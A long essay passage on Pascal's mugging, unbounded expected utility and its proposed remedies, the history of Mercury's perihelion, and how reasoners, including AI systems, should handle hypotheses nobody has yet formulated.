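That is about a thousand times the population of the earth. The next number in the series, 3↑↑4, is 3 raised to the power 7,625,597,484,987 and has about 3.6 trillion digits. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation, so 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of 7,625,597,484,987 threes, each the exponent of the one below. Writing that number out would take far more material than the observable universe contains. The stranger's number has a fourth arrow, but three are enough for everything that follows.

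Nobody can picture 3↑↑↑3, but people can still reason about it. For instance, its last digit is 7, because the last digits of the powers of 3 repeat in the cycle 3, 9, 7, 1, and the exponent here leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by four. People can also underestimate such numbers. In *Pascal's Muggle* (2013), Yudkowsky reports that he has several times seen someone on the internet approximate one as "a billion".

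An agent that maximises *expected utility* gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how good or bad it is. For each action, the agent multiplies each outcome's utility by that outcome's probability and adds up the results. It then picks the action with the highest total. Suppose utility counts lives, and the shortest program for the stranger's story takes 500 bits. That program has to specify a larger world, the computer there that runs our world, and an operator who carries out his threats. The story then has a weight of 2^−500, or about 3 × 10^−151.

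If the stranger threatens only 3↑↑3 people, the expected number of deaths is about 2 × 10^−138, and the agent can safely ignore him. If he changes the last 3 to a 4, the description might grow by 8 bits, which divides the probability by 256. But the number of victims now has 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by 2^−508 removes only about 153 of them, so the agent pays. It would also hand over everything else on earth, because eight billion lives are negligible by comparison.

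A commenter on the 2007 post objected that refusing might just as easily save the victims, so the two possibilities cancel. Another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Yudkowsky later argued that nothing guarantees the possibilities cancel exactly. If the chance that paying saves the victims exceeds the chance that paying kills them by just 2^−600, the difference multiplied by 3↑↑4 still has about 3.6 trillion digits.

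In *Pascal's mugging*, Bostrom (2009) tells the story as a dialogue with much smaller numbers. A mugger who has forgotten his gun claims to be an "Operator of the Seventh Dimension". Asked how likely the mugger is to keep any promise, however generous, Pascal says one in 10 quadrillion. The mugger then promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days in exchange for a wallet worth one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days minus the one day the wallet is worth, so Pascal hands it over.

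Pascal's mistake is to name a probability before he hears the offer. Earlier in the dialogue he is more careful, and says that a promise of 20,000 livres is much less believable than a promise of 100. Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, notes that the mugger does not object to this. Pascal could refuse Bostrom's mugger if his doubt grew fast enough with the size of the promise. Yudkowsky says he would readily give odds of less than one in 10^18 that a random person has the powers the mugger claims. Yudkowsky's own version is harder to escape, because a prior based on description length gives a threat against 3↑↑4 people only slightly less probability than a threat against 3↑↑3.

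Most people would laugh at the stranger and walk on. Yudkowsky worried about an AI built to take such calculations literally, since a computer does not check whether its code is reasonable before running it. He was also puzzled by his own certainty that the calculation gave the wrong answer, because he couldn't say what he was comparing it with.

### A sum that never settles

Even if nobody ever makes such a threat, an agent of this kind is in difficulty, because its hypothesis space already contains the stranger's story and endless variations on it. The mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that their contributions may have no total. In the setting of de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, an agent types a number into an unknown machine, which returns another number, and the agent's utility depends on what comes back. The theorem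 has three conditions:

- The agent's hypotheses about the machine include every computable rule that fits the finite data it has so far.
- A program can calculate, for each of these rules, a positive number that the rule's probability never falls below.
- Utility is unbounded, and its size never falls below that of some unbounded function that a program can compute.

Under these conditions, the expected utility of typing in any number the agent has not yet tried is undefined.

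The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver numbers. Let B(j) be the largest number that any of the first j programs returns when given the agent's input. B exceeds every computable function infinitely often. For each program, there is a hypothesis that the machine will return something whose utility is at least as large, in absolute value, as that program's number. The second condition sets a computable lower bound on the probabilities of these hypotheses, so B exceeds the reciprocal of that bound infinitely often. Each time it does, some hypothesis has a probability that, multiplied by its utility, is at least 1 or at most −1. A sum with infinitely many terms of that size cannot converge.

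A simple series illustrates the result. Suppose an action has a 1/2 chance of gaining 2 lives, a 1/4 chance of losing 4, a 1/8 chance of gaining 8, and so on. Multiplying each chance by its number of lives gives the terms +1, −1, +1, −1, ..., so the running total alternates between 1 and 0. An agent that stops adding at some point will conclude that the action saves one life on average or none, depending on whether it stopped after an odd or even number of terms.

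A computable utility function must therefore be bounded to give every action a definite expected utility. The proof also shows that although the agent's list includes every hypothesis that causes the problem, no program can work out in general which ones they are, because B is uncomputable.

*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly. The paper assumes that utility depends on everything the agent will ever perceive. De Blanc calls this perhaps his most questionable assumption, comparing it to supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about the families themselves. If utility has no upper limit that a program could respect, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility has no such lower limit either, every policy's expected utility is undefined.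 The paper lists four ways to avoid this result: utility that depends on more than perceptions, uncomputable utility, fewer hypotheses, and bounded utility, which de Blanc thinks may be the simplest.

### Capping the stakes, or ignoring small chances

Suppose the agent treats no outcome as worse than 10^15 deaths. The expected loss from the stranger's threat is then at most 2^−500 × 10^15, or about 3 × 10^−136 lives, however many arrows he adds, so the agent keeps its five dollars. Every expected-value sum also converges.

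The cap has strange effects elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe someone for whom 10^10 extra years of happy life come extremely close to the cap. One coin toss offers her those years on heads and an hour of misery on tails. Another offers 10^80 happy years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. She has to prefer the first, because making the happy life 10^70 times as long adds less value than one more second of misery takes away.

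Bounded value can also make a choice depend on events that nobody can influence. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report a similarly happy past but can't rule out that an earlier generation falsified the records. If the records are accurate, the world is already close to the cap, so a modest benefit for everyone alive adds almost nothing. The citizens might therefore do better with a policy that benefits only a few people, and only if the records were falsified.

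There is an argument for some cap on the value of human lives. Suppose a human brain has a quadrillion connections, each with a thousand possible settings. That allows at most 10^(3 × 10^15) different brains, so 3↑↑↑3 simulated people would be almost entirely exact duplicates. If duplicates add no value, the total value of human lives is bounded. But this bound is far too high to help in the alley, because it still has about three quadrillion digits after the agent multiplies it by 2^−500. The agent needs a much lower cap to keep the five dollars, and there is no obvious reason to choose one except to get that result.

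A capped agent therefore reasons correctly about the threat if its designers really are indifferent between 10^15 deaths and 3↑↑↑3 deaths. Otherwise it misreads the threat, because it has replaced the enormous number with a smaller one and has no way to notice the loss.

A second remedy is to leave utilities unchanged and ignore outcomes whose probability is below some threshold. Beckstead and Thomas trace the idea to a letter that Nicolaus Bernoulli wrote in 1714. The simplest version fails because any outcome consists of many slightly different ones. Ten more years of life could unfold in countless ways, and each of them, described in enough detail, falls below the threshold. An agent that ignored them all would see no reason to want the ten years.

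They repair the rule so that the agent ignores the most extreme results at either end of the range, except to break ties. The repaired rule still makes the threshold far too important. If the threshold is one in 100,000, a chance just below it of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating a single life. *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* looks for a principled reason to neglect some probabilities, but concedes that the choice of threshold remains somewhat arbitrary.

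With any reasonable threshold, this agent makes decisions as if the stranger's story were impossible. This is milder than assigning the story a prior of zero, because the agent still updates the story's probability by Bayes' rule and will consider the story if enough evidence raises it above the threshold.

### Dividing by the number of people

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a third remedy, the *leverage penalty*. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, he first proposed it in a comment on the 2007 post. The penalty divides the probability of a hypothesis by the number of people the agent could affect if it were true. A threat against N people then has a probability of at most 1/N, so the expected loss is at most one life, however large N is. If the agent also keeps the penalty for long descriptions, the expected loss from the stranger's threat falls to 2^−500 lives.

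The penalty divides by this number because, if N people exist and their fate depends on one person's decision, hardly any of them can be that person. Yudkowsky allows for up to ten people who share responsibility and ten occasions on which somebody's fate could be settled, so a randomly chosen person has at most a 100/N chance of being in such a position. Combining this penalty with the one for length also avoids de Blanc's result, because large payoffs now reduce the probabilities and the theorem's second condition fails.

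A different penalty, on hypotheses that require a lot of computation, would also lower the probability of the stranger's story. Yudkowsky doubted that this penalty would be accurate, because it would favour the theory that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which would take less computation than real stars.

The leverage penalty also has a serious drawback, because it can lead someone to dismiss any evidence that an offer to save a vast number of lives is real. *Pascal's Muggle* takes its title from this problem ("Muggle" is the word for a non-magical person in the Harry Potter books). In that essay, a stranger offers to save a googolplex of lives, which is 10^(10^100), and a man refuses. The stranger tears a hole in the sky, and people in the next street start screaming. The man still refuses because he thinks no experience could outweigh a prior of one in a googolplex, and that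 it would always be more likely that his neurons had rearranged themselves to fake the experience.

Some invented figures make the problem clearer. Suppose that the stranger's story, apart from the number of people, has a prior of 10^−12. If it is true, the agent is certain to see the hole in the sky. If it is false, there is a one in 10^20 chance that the agent will see the hole anyway, through a delusion or a hoax. Without the leverage penalty, the odds after the hole appears are

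10^−12 × 10^20 = 10^8 to 1 in favour of the story

so the agent should believe it. Now suppose the stranger offers to save 10^100 people, and the agent applies the penalty. The prior falls to 10^−112, and the odds become 10^−92 to 1, which is as good as certainty that he is lying. If the same delusion could produce every later sign as well, further evidence doesn't help. With these figures, the agent could never think it more likely than not that it was in a position to affect more than about 10^8 people.

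Better evidence raises this limit. The experience of an ordinary life on earth is much harder to fake than one hole in the sky, and Yudkowsky thinks it can overcome a penalty of around 10^−68, his estimate for humans whose choices determine the future of the reachable universe. His most generous limit on the evidence a human could get from a century of perception is odds of 10^(10^26) to 1, which is still far short of 3↑↑5, let alone 3↑↑↑3.

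The penalty can also interfere with ordinary science. In the same essay, a physicist finds simple equations that fit petabytes of telescope data on dark energy. Her colleague works out that, if she is right, humanity's descendants could use dark energy to support a googolplex of people. People alive today could prevent this by destroying themselves, which would give them enormous leverage, so the colleague rejects the equations. An AI that reasoned like him might still predict every telescope reading correctly, by preferring a slightly longer theory in which the equations hold except where somebody tries to use them for computing on that scale. As with the halting box, the AI's good predictions would hide the fact that it refuses to consider the claim that dark energy could support so many people.

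The penalised agent's actions may still be more sensible than its beliefs. Yudkowsky considers evidence that favours the stranger's story by a billion to one. This evidence raises the story's probability from 1/N to 10^9/N, and multiplying by N lives gives an expected benefit of a billion lives. The agent therefore hands over the five dollars, though it remains practically certain that it is wasting them. Since N cancels, the agent would do the same if the stranger added another arrow to the number. Yudkowsky finds this suspiciously clever. The calculation also leaves out the penalty for length. Including that penalty, a factor of 2^−500, reduces the expected benefit to about 3 × 10^−142 lives, so the agent keeps its money.

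So under the leverage penalty, the agent cannot believe the possibility, even when it acts on it. Yudkowsky still ends up favouring a combination of the two penalties, because he sees no better way to make the sums converge. He says he would react to the hole in the sky by reconsidering the prior. A reasoner that gave something a probability of 10^−100 and then saw evidence for it of 10^10 to 1 should ask whether the evidence is weaker than it looks and whether its original confidence was justified, rather than simply settle on 10^−90.

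This reaction comes close to flagging, since the agent recognises that its own estimate is unreliable. Yudkowsky defends this departure from Bayes' rule by arguing that a reasoner with limited computing power can't work out everything its assumptions imply, so it may discover that it set a prior wrongly. He admits that the proposal is "formally a tad underspecified" and calls the whole problem wide open. An agent that revised its priors whenever it was surprised would need some way to tell whether a prior was wrong or someone had tricked it.

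### Paying the stranger

Perhaps the agent should pay. Beckstead and Thomas show that any policy on small chances of enormous gains has at least one unwelcome implication, so the apparent absurdity of paying does not settle the matter. In their example, a dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with a probability of 99.9%. Then he offers a hundred years at 99.9% of that probability, and so on. Each exchange looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them she holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that has less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

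She has three options. If she refuses one of the exchanges, she is *timid*, because there is some gain so large that no increase in it would compensate her for a tiny extra risk. If she accepts them all and judges the last ticket better than the first, she is *reckless*, because she gives up a guaranteed good for an arbitrarily small chance of a larger one. Otherwise she must say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which abandons the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

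The cap and the threshold are both timid. The leverage penalty doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings, because it changes the probabilities without specifying how to choose once they are set. An agent with the penalty and unbounded utility is still reckless, but it will rarely meet a long shot that it judges worth taking. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* defends penalising large stakes in the prior as the most promising justification for refusing the mugger, but grants that the agent might still take some long shots.

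Wilkinson (2020, *In defence of fanaticism*) accepts the reckless option, which he calls fanaticism. He argues that anyone who rejects it must turn down attractive trade-offs like the devil's. They must also either rank lotteries with the same structure inconsistently or be absurdly sensitive to tiny differences in probability. Their rankings will depend on remote events that their choices can't affect, such as events in ancient Egypt, and they will often fail to rank two lotteries as they already know they would if they learned more. Harris (*Summary*) illustrates the choice with a donation of £1,500. The money will very probably save a life if it goes to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. It could instead go to a charity that hopes to simulate brains so that valuable life can continue indefinitely, though this is probably physically impossible.

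Recklessness also has problems. The St Petersburg gamble offers a 1/2 chance of 2 units of utility, a 1/4 chance of 4, a 1/8 chance of 8, and so on. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. This makes the gamble better than any prize it can give, so a winner would always want to return the prize and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory faces a version of this problem, even if it doesn't use expected utility. With some weak further assumptions, reckless agents must also prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward. But they suggest that human intuitions about arbitrarily large payoffs may not deserve much trust.

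Wilkinson's arguments make it harder to dismiss the reckless agent as irrational, but they don't solve the problem facing the agent de Blanc describes. One can coherently prefer a tiny chance of a vast benefit to a certain small one when those are the only two possibilities. But an agent with a prior over all computable hypotheses has to add up infinitely many such chances, and the sum may not exist. If the agent reports that it cannot rank its options, it reveals the problem. A real computer, though, would probably stop after some number of hypotheses and act on the running total as if it were the full sum, even though a different stopping point could reverse the answer.

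If designers tested a system by sending a stranger to threaten it, and it kept its money, they would learn little. A system with a cap, a threshold or a leverage penalty would refuse to pay, and so would one that took 3↑↑↑3 to be about a billion, because a billion deaths at a probability of 2^−500 is a negligible risk. To tell these systems apart, the designers would have to vary the story. If they raised the probability to one in a thousand, a system that had mistaken the number for a billion would start to bargain, and would offer at most what it would pay to save a million people. To detect a leverage penalty, they could give the system good evidence for a harmless physical theory and then mention how many people the theory would allow to exist.

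## Mercury's orbit and the theory nobody had formulated

An agent whose hypotheses include every computer program has too many possibilities to add up. Scientists usually consider only a few hypotheses, and the true one may not be among them. This happened to the nineteenth-century astronomers who studied Mercury. They could say that some theory they lacked might be true, but nobody could state that theory for more than fifty years.

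The point of Mercury's elliptical orbit closest to the sun, the *perihelion*, gradually moves around the sun because the other planets pull on Mercury. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated how fast this should happen under Newton's law of gravity. ThatsMaths' *Mercury's Mercurial Orbit* (2022) puts the expected movement at 527 arcseconds a century and the observed movement at about 565. Le Verrier could not explain the difference of 38 arcseconds a century, about a hundredth of a degree. Sheehan and Misch report that later calculations raised the discrepancy to 43 arcseconds. Brian Koberlein calculates that on each 88-day orbit, Mercury reaches its perihelion about half a second later than Newton's law predicts.

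Le Verrier had solved a similar problem before. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, he calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this, and in 1846 astronomers found Neptune there. In 1859 he suggested that Mercury was also being disturbed, by "a planet, or if one prefers a group of smaller planets" (quoted in PBS's *The Ninth Planet That Wasn't*). That same year a country doctor, Edmond Lescarbault, said he had seen a small object cross the face of the sun. Le Verrier visited him, believed him and announced the discovery of a planet, Vulcan. The New York Times hailed it as one of the great discoveries of the century, according to Worrall (2015). Astronomers searched for decades, and several claimed to have seen Vulcan, but nobody could confirm it. Le Verrier still believed in Vulcan when he died in 1877, according to MacTutor, an online history of mathematics.

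Another idea was that Newton's law was slightly wrong. Newton's gravity weakens with the square of the distance. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that an exponent of 2.00000016 instead of 2 would account for Mercury. Raising the exponent by a small amount δ turns the ellipse by δ/2 of a full circle on each orbit. A full circle is 1,296,000 arcseconds, and Mercury completes about 415 orbits in a century, so the extra movement is

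1,296,000 × 0.00000008 × 415 ≈ 43 arcseconds

Hall's law turned out not to fit the motion of the moon.

Albert Einstein published the right explanation on 18 November 1915, shortly before he arrived at the final equations of general relativity, as MathPages' *8.10 Conquering the Perihelion* recounts. In his theory, mass curves space and time, and the perihelion moves on each orbit by an extra angle (in radians) of

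6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

G is the gravitational constant, M is the sun's mass, c is the speed of light, a is half the orbit's longest diameter, and e measures how far the orbit is from a circle. For Mercury, the formula gives 0.1035 arcseconds per orbit, or 43 a century. Einstein's earlier attempts had given only 18 a century, according to the University of Seville's *Einstein and the perihelion of Mercury*. Einstein could not adjust any number in the formula to fit Mercury, whereas Le Verrier could vary Vulcan's mass and distance, and Hall chose his exponent to get the answer he wanted.

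Le Verrier attributed the anomaly to a familiar kind of object when it was the effect of an unknown law. He wasn't careless. *The Mercury Puzzle* explains that relativity hardly affects planets as far out as Uranus, so an anomaly there had to come from unseen matter. His success with Neptune therefore couldn't have shown him that the same method would fail closer to the sun.

### A hypothesis called "something else"

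An astronomer in the 1870s might assign a probability of 0.5 to Vulcan, 0.2 to an altered law of gravity, and the remaining 0.3 to the catch-all hypothesis that the truth is something else. The catch-all includes general relativity, so she hasn't excluded that theory even though she has never heard of it.

The statisticians Leonard Savage and George Barnard argued about how useful this is in a 1962 discussion, reprinted in Error Statistics' *G.A. Barnard* (2017). Savage thought one could complete any list of hypotheses by adding "something else". Barnard asked for the probability that a penny will land heads if "something else" is true. Nobody knows, so "something else", like the patient's rare disorder, has a prior but no likelihood.

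Suppose the astronomer's colleagues look for Vulcan and find nothing. She thinks they had a 10% chance of missing it if it exists, and were certain to find nothing if the law of gravity is different. She also needs the probability of an empty search if the truth is something else. That probability is 100% if the truth is a new theory of gravity, but it might be 10% if the truth is some strange kind of matter, which the telescopes would probably have shown. If she uses 100%, multiplying priors by likelihoods gives 0.05, 0.2 and 0.3, and the catch-all rises from 30% to 55%. If she uses 10%, the last product is 0.03, and the catch-all falls to 11%. The same empty search can make her much more or much less worried that her list is incomplete, depending on a probability she has no way to choose.

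Savage conceded that such numbers are vague, but thought the method workable if one could honestly call "something else" rather improbable. If the astronomer had initially given the catch-all a probability of only 1%, its final probability would have been between 0.3% and 3%, so the vagueness would hardly have mattered.

Such a small number may not be justified. In 2006 the philosopher Kyle Stanford argued that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of serious alternatives to their theories. They often defend a theory by eliminating its rivals, which works only if the true theory is among those considered. His main cases are the nineteenth-century theories of heredity proposed by Charles Darwin, Francis Galton and August Weismann. Each of them overlooked alternatives that fitted the evidence of the day about as well and that later biologists took seriously. Stanford calls these *unconceived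 alternatives* and expects that today's scientists are missing some too.

Science now employs far more people, who search more systematically, which is a reason to assign less probability to theories nobody has formulated than Darwin should have. But there is little reason to treat that probability as negligible, since most of those people learned the same theories from similar textbooks.

Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015), in *New theory about old evidence*, follow the philosopher Abner Shimony's 1970 suggestion to give the catch-all no number. The astronomer can still compare the hypotheses on her list. The failure to find Vulcan changes the odds of Vulcan against an altered law from 5:2 to 1:4, whatever the catch-all might have predicted. But she can no longer say how probable Vulcan is, only how probable it would be if one of her two explanations were right. When somebody in the 1962 discussion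 proposed bets conditional on one of the listed explanations being right, Barnard replied that this was not what they wanted.

It isn't obvious that "something else" has a definite meaning. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, point out that to understand "none of the above", one seems to need some idea of the full range of possibilities, which the astronomer lacks. Wenmackers and Romeijn define it by fixing the possible observations in advance, treating a hypothesis as a way of assigning probabilities to them, and letting the catch-all contain every assignment that isn't on the list. That works for the position of Mercury, which astronomers already knew how to measure, but not for theories that lead people to make kinds of observation they hadn't thought of. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends catch-alls by arguing that people who become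 aware of new possibilities are learning to draw finer distinctions within what they already believed. On this view, the astronomer's "something else" always included relativity, but she couldn't pick it out. This justifies the catch-all but doesn't give her the missing likelihood.

### Making room for a new theory

Suppose somebody explains general relativity to the astronomer before the search begins. As with the alternating coin, Bayes' rule has no step for adding the theory to her list. The philosopher John Earman discussed this *problem of new theories* in 1992. Awareness growth is the change in beliefs that follows when somebody considers a new possibility.

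Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, proposed a simple rule for it. When a new possibility appears, the old ones should keep the same probabilities relative to one another. If the astronomer gives general relativity 0.25 and takes all of it from the catch-all, her new probabilities are

- Vulcan: 0.5
- an altered law of gravity: 0.2
- general relativity: 0.25
- something else: 0.05

Vulcan is still two and a half times as probable as an altered law. The rule also works without a catch-all. If she had started with 5/7 on Vulcan and 2/7 on the altered law, she could give relativity 0.25 by reducing both by a quarter, to about 0.54 and 0.21, which keeps their ratio at 5:2.

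With relativity on the list, she can learn much more from the empty search. The products for the three named hypotheses are now 0.05, 0.2 and 0.25, and "something else" can add at most 0.05, whatever it would have predicted. The probability of relativity is therefore between 45% and 50%.

The rule doesn't justify giving relativity 0.25. Relativity's best support was the 43 arcseconds, which astronomers had known about for decades, and under Bayes' rule, updating on a fact that is already known changes nothing. Wenmackers and Romeijn suggest that the astronomer should give the new theory the prior she would have given it before she saw the evidence, then recalculate. In their example, a food inspector tests five dishes in a restaurant, and all five test positive for salmonella. She had assumed that each dish has a 1% chance of infection in a careful kitchen and a 20% chance in a careless one.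 Five infected dishes therefore have a probability of 10^−10 if the kitchen is careful and 0.2^5 = 0.00032 if it is careless. She then wonders whether her test strips were contaminated, which would make five positive results certain. If she gives all three hypotheses the same prior, contamination is 1/0.00032 = 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

The inspector's results were very improbable under both of her hypotheses, which suggested that her list was incomplete. An AI could watch for the same clue, but Le Verrier would not have had it. He could make Vulcan explain an anomaly of either 38 or 43 arcseconds per century by changing the planet's assumed mass or distance from the sun.

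Earman also worried that each new theory's probability has to come out of what its predecessors left in the catch-all. If every new theory takes five-sixths of what remains, relativity gets 0.25, the next theory about 0.04 and the one after that 0.007, each getting less merely because it arrived later. Wenmackers and Romeijn avoid this by leaving the catch-all's probability unspecified, but then the astronomer can once again only compare theories and can't say how probable any of them is.

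### When the old ratios should change

Reverse Bayesianism fails if the new idea is itself a reason to favour one of the old ones. In an example from Steele and Stefánsson, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that they are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Another friend then suggests that they might be planning a surprise party for his birthday. He has seen nothing new, but he should now think an affair less likely compared with friendship. Steele and Stefánsson say that special relativity, Einstein's earlier theory, likewise changed how physicists who first heard of it compared two claims they already understood: that everyone measures the same speed of light, and that the measured speed depends on how fast the observer is moving.

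One could save the rule by splitting the change into two steps. The man would first add the surprise party to his list without changing any ratios, and then learn from it. Steele and Stefánsson reject this because nothing happens between the steps for him to learn from.

*Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes* (Mahtani, 2020) gives two examples that are harder to answer. In one, a guest is staying in a flat that Bob rents from a landlord who also lives there. The guest hears singing in the shower and assigns a probability of 0.5 each to the singer being the landlord or Bob. Since Bob is the only tenant he knows of, the probability that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. He then realizes that there may be another tenant. He should keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, for instance at 0.4 each, and give the remaining 0.2 to the other tenant, which raises the probability that the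 singer is a tenant to 0.6.

In the other example, someone is about to toss a fair coin. An onlooker believes that the tails side always shows a lion, so she gives heads, tails and "it lands with the lion up" a probability of 0.5 each. She then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. Tails should stay at 0.5, and some of the lion's probability should move to Stonehenge. The two examples have the same structure and the same starting numbers, but the guest must preserve the ratio between landlord and Bob, while the onlooker must preserve the ratio between heads and tails. No rule based only on the old probabilities can get both right.

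The astronomer has to make the same choice. Leaving the catch-all aside, suppose a different exponent is the only way she can imagine Newton's law being wrong, and she gives it a probability of 2/7. When she hears about relativity, she could treat it like another tenant and become more confident that Newton's law is wrong. Or she could treat it like Stonehenge, keep the probability that Newton's law is wrong at 2/7, and divide it between the two alternatives. The right choice depends on why she chose 2/7, which her list of probabilities doesn't record. Stonehenge is the better model if she was judging how well Newton's law had held up over two centuries, while the tenant is better if she just found an exponent of 2.00000016 implausible.

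Mahtani explains this by saying that people have attitudes to possibilities they have never consciously considered. A guest who has often visited a small flat would be astonished to meet another tenant there, while a guest in what looks like shared accommodation would hardly react. This difference existed before either guest thought of the possibility. The explanation seems right for tenants and coins. But Mahtani says she doesn't try to explain cases involving radically new concepts, and curved space-time was probably such a concept for an astronomer in the 1870s.

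Others have tried to repair the theory. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, answers Mahtani by separating the change in what a person can consider from the later extension of her beliefs to the new possibilities. He argues that a rule for the second has to wait for a theory of the first. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out some of the old possibilities. Pettigrew found that the standard arguments for Bayes' rule all support the same response to new evidence but support different rules for new possibilities. So the designers of an AI have no settled rule for how it should respond to a new idea.

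### Counting past surprises

A machine could at least keep better records than the astronomers did. Suppose it lists possible explanations whenever it starts on a question, and later checks the list against the answer. If the right answer was missing from 30 of its first 200 lists, it has some reason to put about 15% on "something else" next time. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin that sets the probability of the catch-all from a person's past experience of overlooking things.

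A related method, the *Good–Turing estimate*, gives the probability that the next case will be of a kind never seen before. The statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the basic idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking codes. The estimate is

probability of a new kind ≈ n₁ / N

where N is the number of cases so far and n₁ is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once. Suppose the machine sorts its 200 answers by kind of explanation and finds 18 kinds that have come up only once. The estimate is 18/200, or 9%. To see why this makes sense, one can take out each case in turn and ask whether its kind appears anywhere among the other 199. It fails to appear for exactly 18 of the 200, and each of those would have been a surprise if it had come last.

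The method needs many similar cases. In 1859, Le Verrier had mainly one earlier case of explaining a planet's unexpected motion, that of Uranus. With one case, the estimate is 1/1, or 100%. That would have been right about Mercury, but only by chance, because any single case gives 100%. The record also has to be correct. If the machine had marked Mercury as solved when Le Verrier announced Vulcan, it would have had two cases of "an unseen planet" and no kind that had occurred only once. The estimate would have dropped to zero, even though explaining Mercury's motion required a new theory of gravity.

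Designers could test such a machine on past discoveries. They would give it only the evidence available before each one, then compare the probability it puts on "something else" with how often its lists of explanations were incomplete. The test would need many discoveries, none of which the machine had read about. Good results would show that it can recognize when a list is incomplete, but only for gaps that people have since filled.

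The record may even provide a rough likelihood for the catch-all. Suppose that in 24 of the 30 cases where the answer wasn't on the list, a search for the listed things found nothing. The machine could then use 80%, where the astronomer had to choose between 10% and 100%. With her original probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3, the empty search would raise "something else" from 30% to 49%, a useful warning that the explanation probably isn't a planet.

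However, the machine could not have worked out from a record of past surprises that the answer was 43 arcseconds, or that clocks run slower near a heavy object. The slowing of clocks follows from general relativity, and engineers have to allow for it in satellite navigation. To draw conclusions like these, the machine would need the theory, or at least a formula that gives the same results.

A superintelligent system might have found the correction to Newton's law without the theory of relativity. To a very good approximation, relativity gives Mercury the orbit it would have under Newton's law if gravity were stronger by a fraction 3v²/c², where v is the planet's speed at right angles to its direction from the sun and c is the speed of light. The expression is short, and astronomers had already measured both quantities by 1859. A program that tried millions of small corrections to Newton's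 law could have found this one and tested it on the other planets. A computer can calculate Mercury's orbit under relativity, so even the Solomonoff prior, which excludes the aliens' halting box, gives some weight from the start to programs that do so.

A correct formula is weak evidence that whoever produced it understands gravity. In 1898 Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published the same formula for the advance of Mercury's perihelion that Einstein later derived, but his theory incorrectly predicted how much gravity bends light. Designers who checked the formula only against planetary orbits would have had no reason to doubt his theory.

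### Acting before the theory arrives

Astronomers could wait until 1915 for a theory that explained Mercury's orbit, but many decisions have to be made before every possibility is known. *Open-minded updatelessness* considers AI systems that might commit themselves to a strategy too early. For example, a system that hasn't conceived of the other side's idea of fairness could enter a negotiation and bind itself to demands it would otherwise never have made.

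In *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that a similar problem undermines any attempt to choose what is best for everyone over the whole future. An impartial altruist wants to compare the total consequences of her options, but she can't conceive of many of the consequences that matter. DiGiovanni asks what happens if she tries to include them anyway, in what he calls *unawareness-inclusive expected value*.

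Invented numbers show the difficulty. Suppose that charity A does 10 units more good than charity B as far as anyone can foresee, and that there is a 30% chance that something nobody has thought of will decide the comparison instead. Let y be A's average advantage in that case. A's overall advantage is then

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × y = 7 + 0.3y

If y could reasonably be anything from −100 to 100, the result could be anything from −23 to 37, so the altruist can't tell which charity is better. A Good–Turing estimate might help her settle on the 30%, but it wouldn't help her estimate y.

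DiGiovanni concludes that she should suspend judgment, which differs from finding the charities equally good. If they were equal, one extra unit of good from A would make A the better choice. Here the extra unit only moves the range to between −22 and 38, so she still can't decide.

One could object that the unknown effects are as likely to be good as bad, so y should be zero and A is better by 7. DiGiovanni asks what would justify assuming that they cancel, though he doesn't claim that they tend to be harmful. Setting y at −25 would be enough to make B better, and the altruist has no evidence precise enough to rule that out. His position is stronger than it may look, because people who think about the far future have often found considerations that reversed their view of whether a project was good or bad.

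Critics have asked how far the argument extends. Someone choosing a surgeon also overlooks some consequences, yet she can reasonably prefer the surgeon with the better record. DiGiovanni needs a point at which someone's understanding becomes too coarse to support even a best guess, and that point is hard to locate. He replies that the total good of the whole future is beyond that point, wherever it lies. This is plausible for most large projects, though there may be artificial cases where someone could tell that one option is better overall.

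In *Cluelessness*, a later restatement, DiGiovanni separates the argument into three premises so that critics can say which one they reject. *A challenge to Premise 1 of the unawareness argument* responds to his requirement that anyone who prefers an option should in some sense expect an idealised agent, who could weigh every consequence, to prefer it too. It argues that a person could learn what such an agent would prefer without knowing its reasons, as the child watching chess does when she believes the players who tell her there is a forced mate. But the players can prove themselves right in four moves, whereas nobody has a record of correct verdicts about the whole future, so a superintelligent adviser would also have trouble showing that its verdicts deserved trust.

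Another response is to stop comparing totals. Magnus Vinding, whose comment DiGiovanni answers in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*, says we would be right to help a stranger in torment even if we couldn't say whether this improved the world overall. Most people would agree, but this reason for helping doesn't depend on impartial totals, so it doesn't challenge DiGiovanni's conclusion about them.

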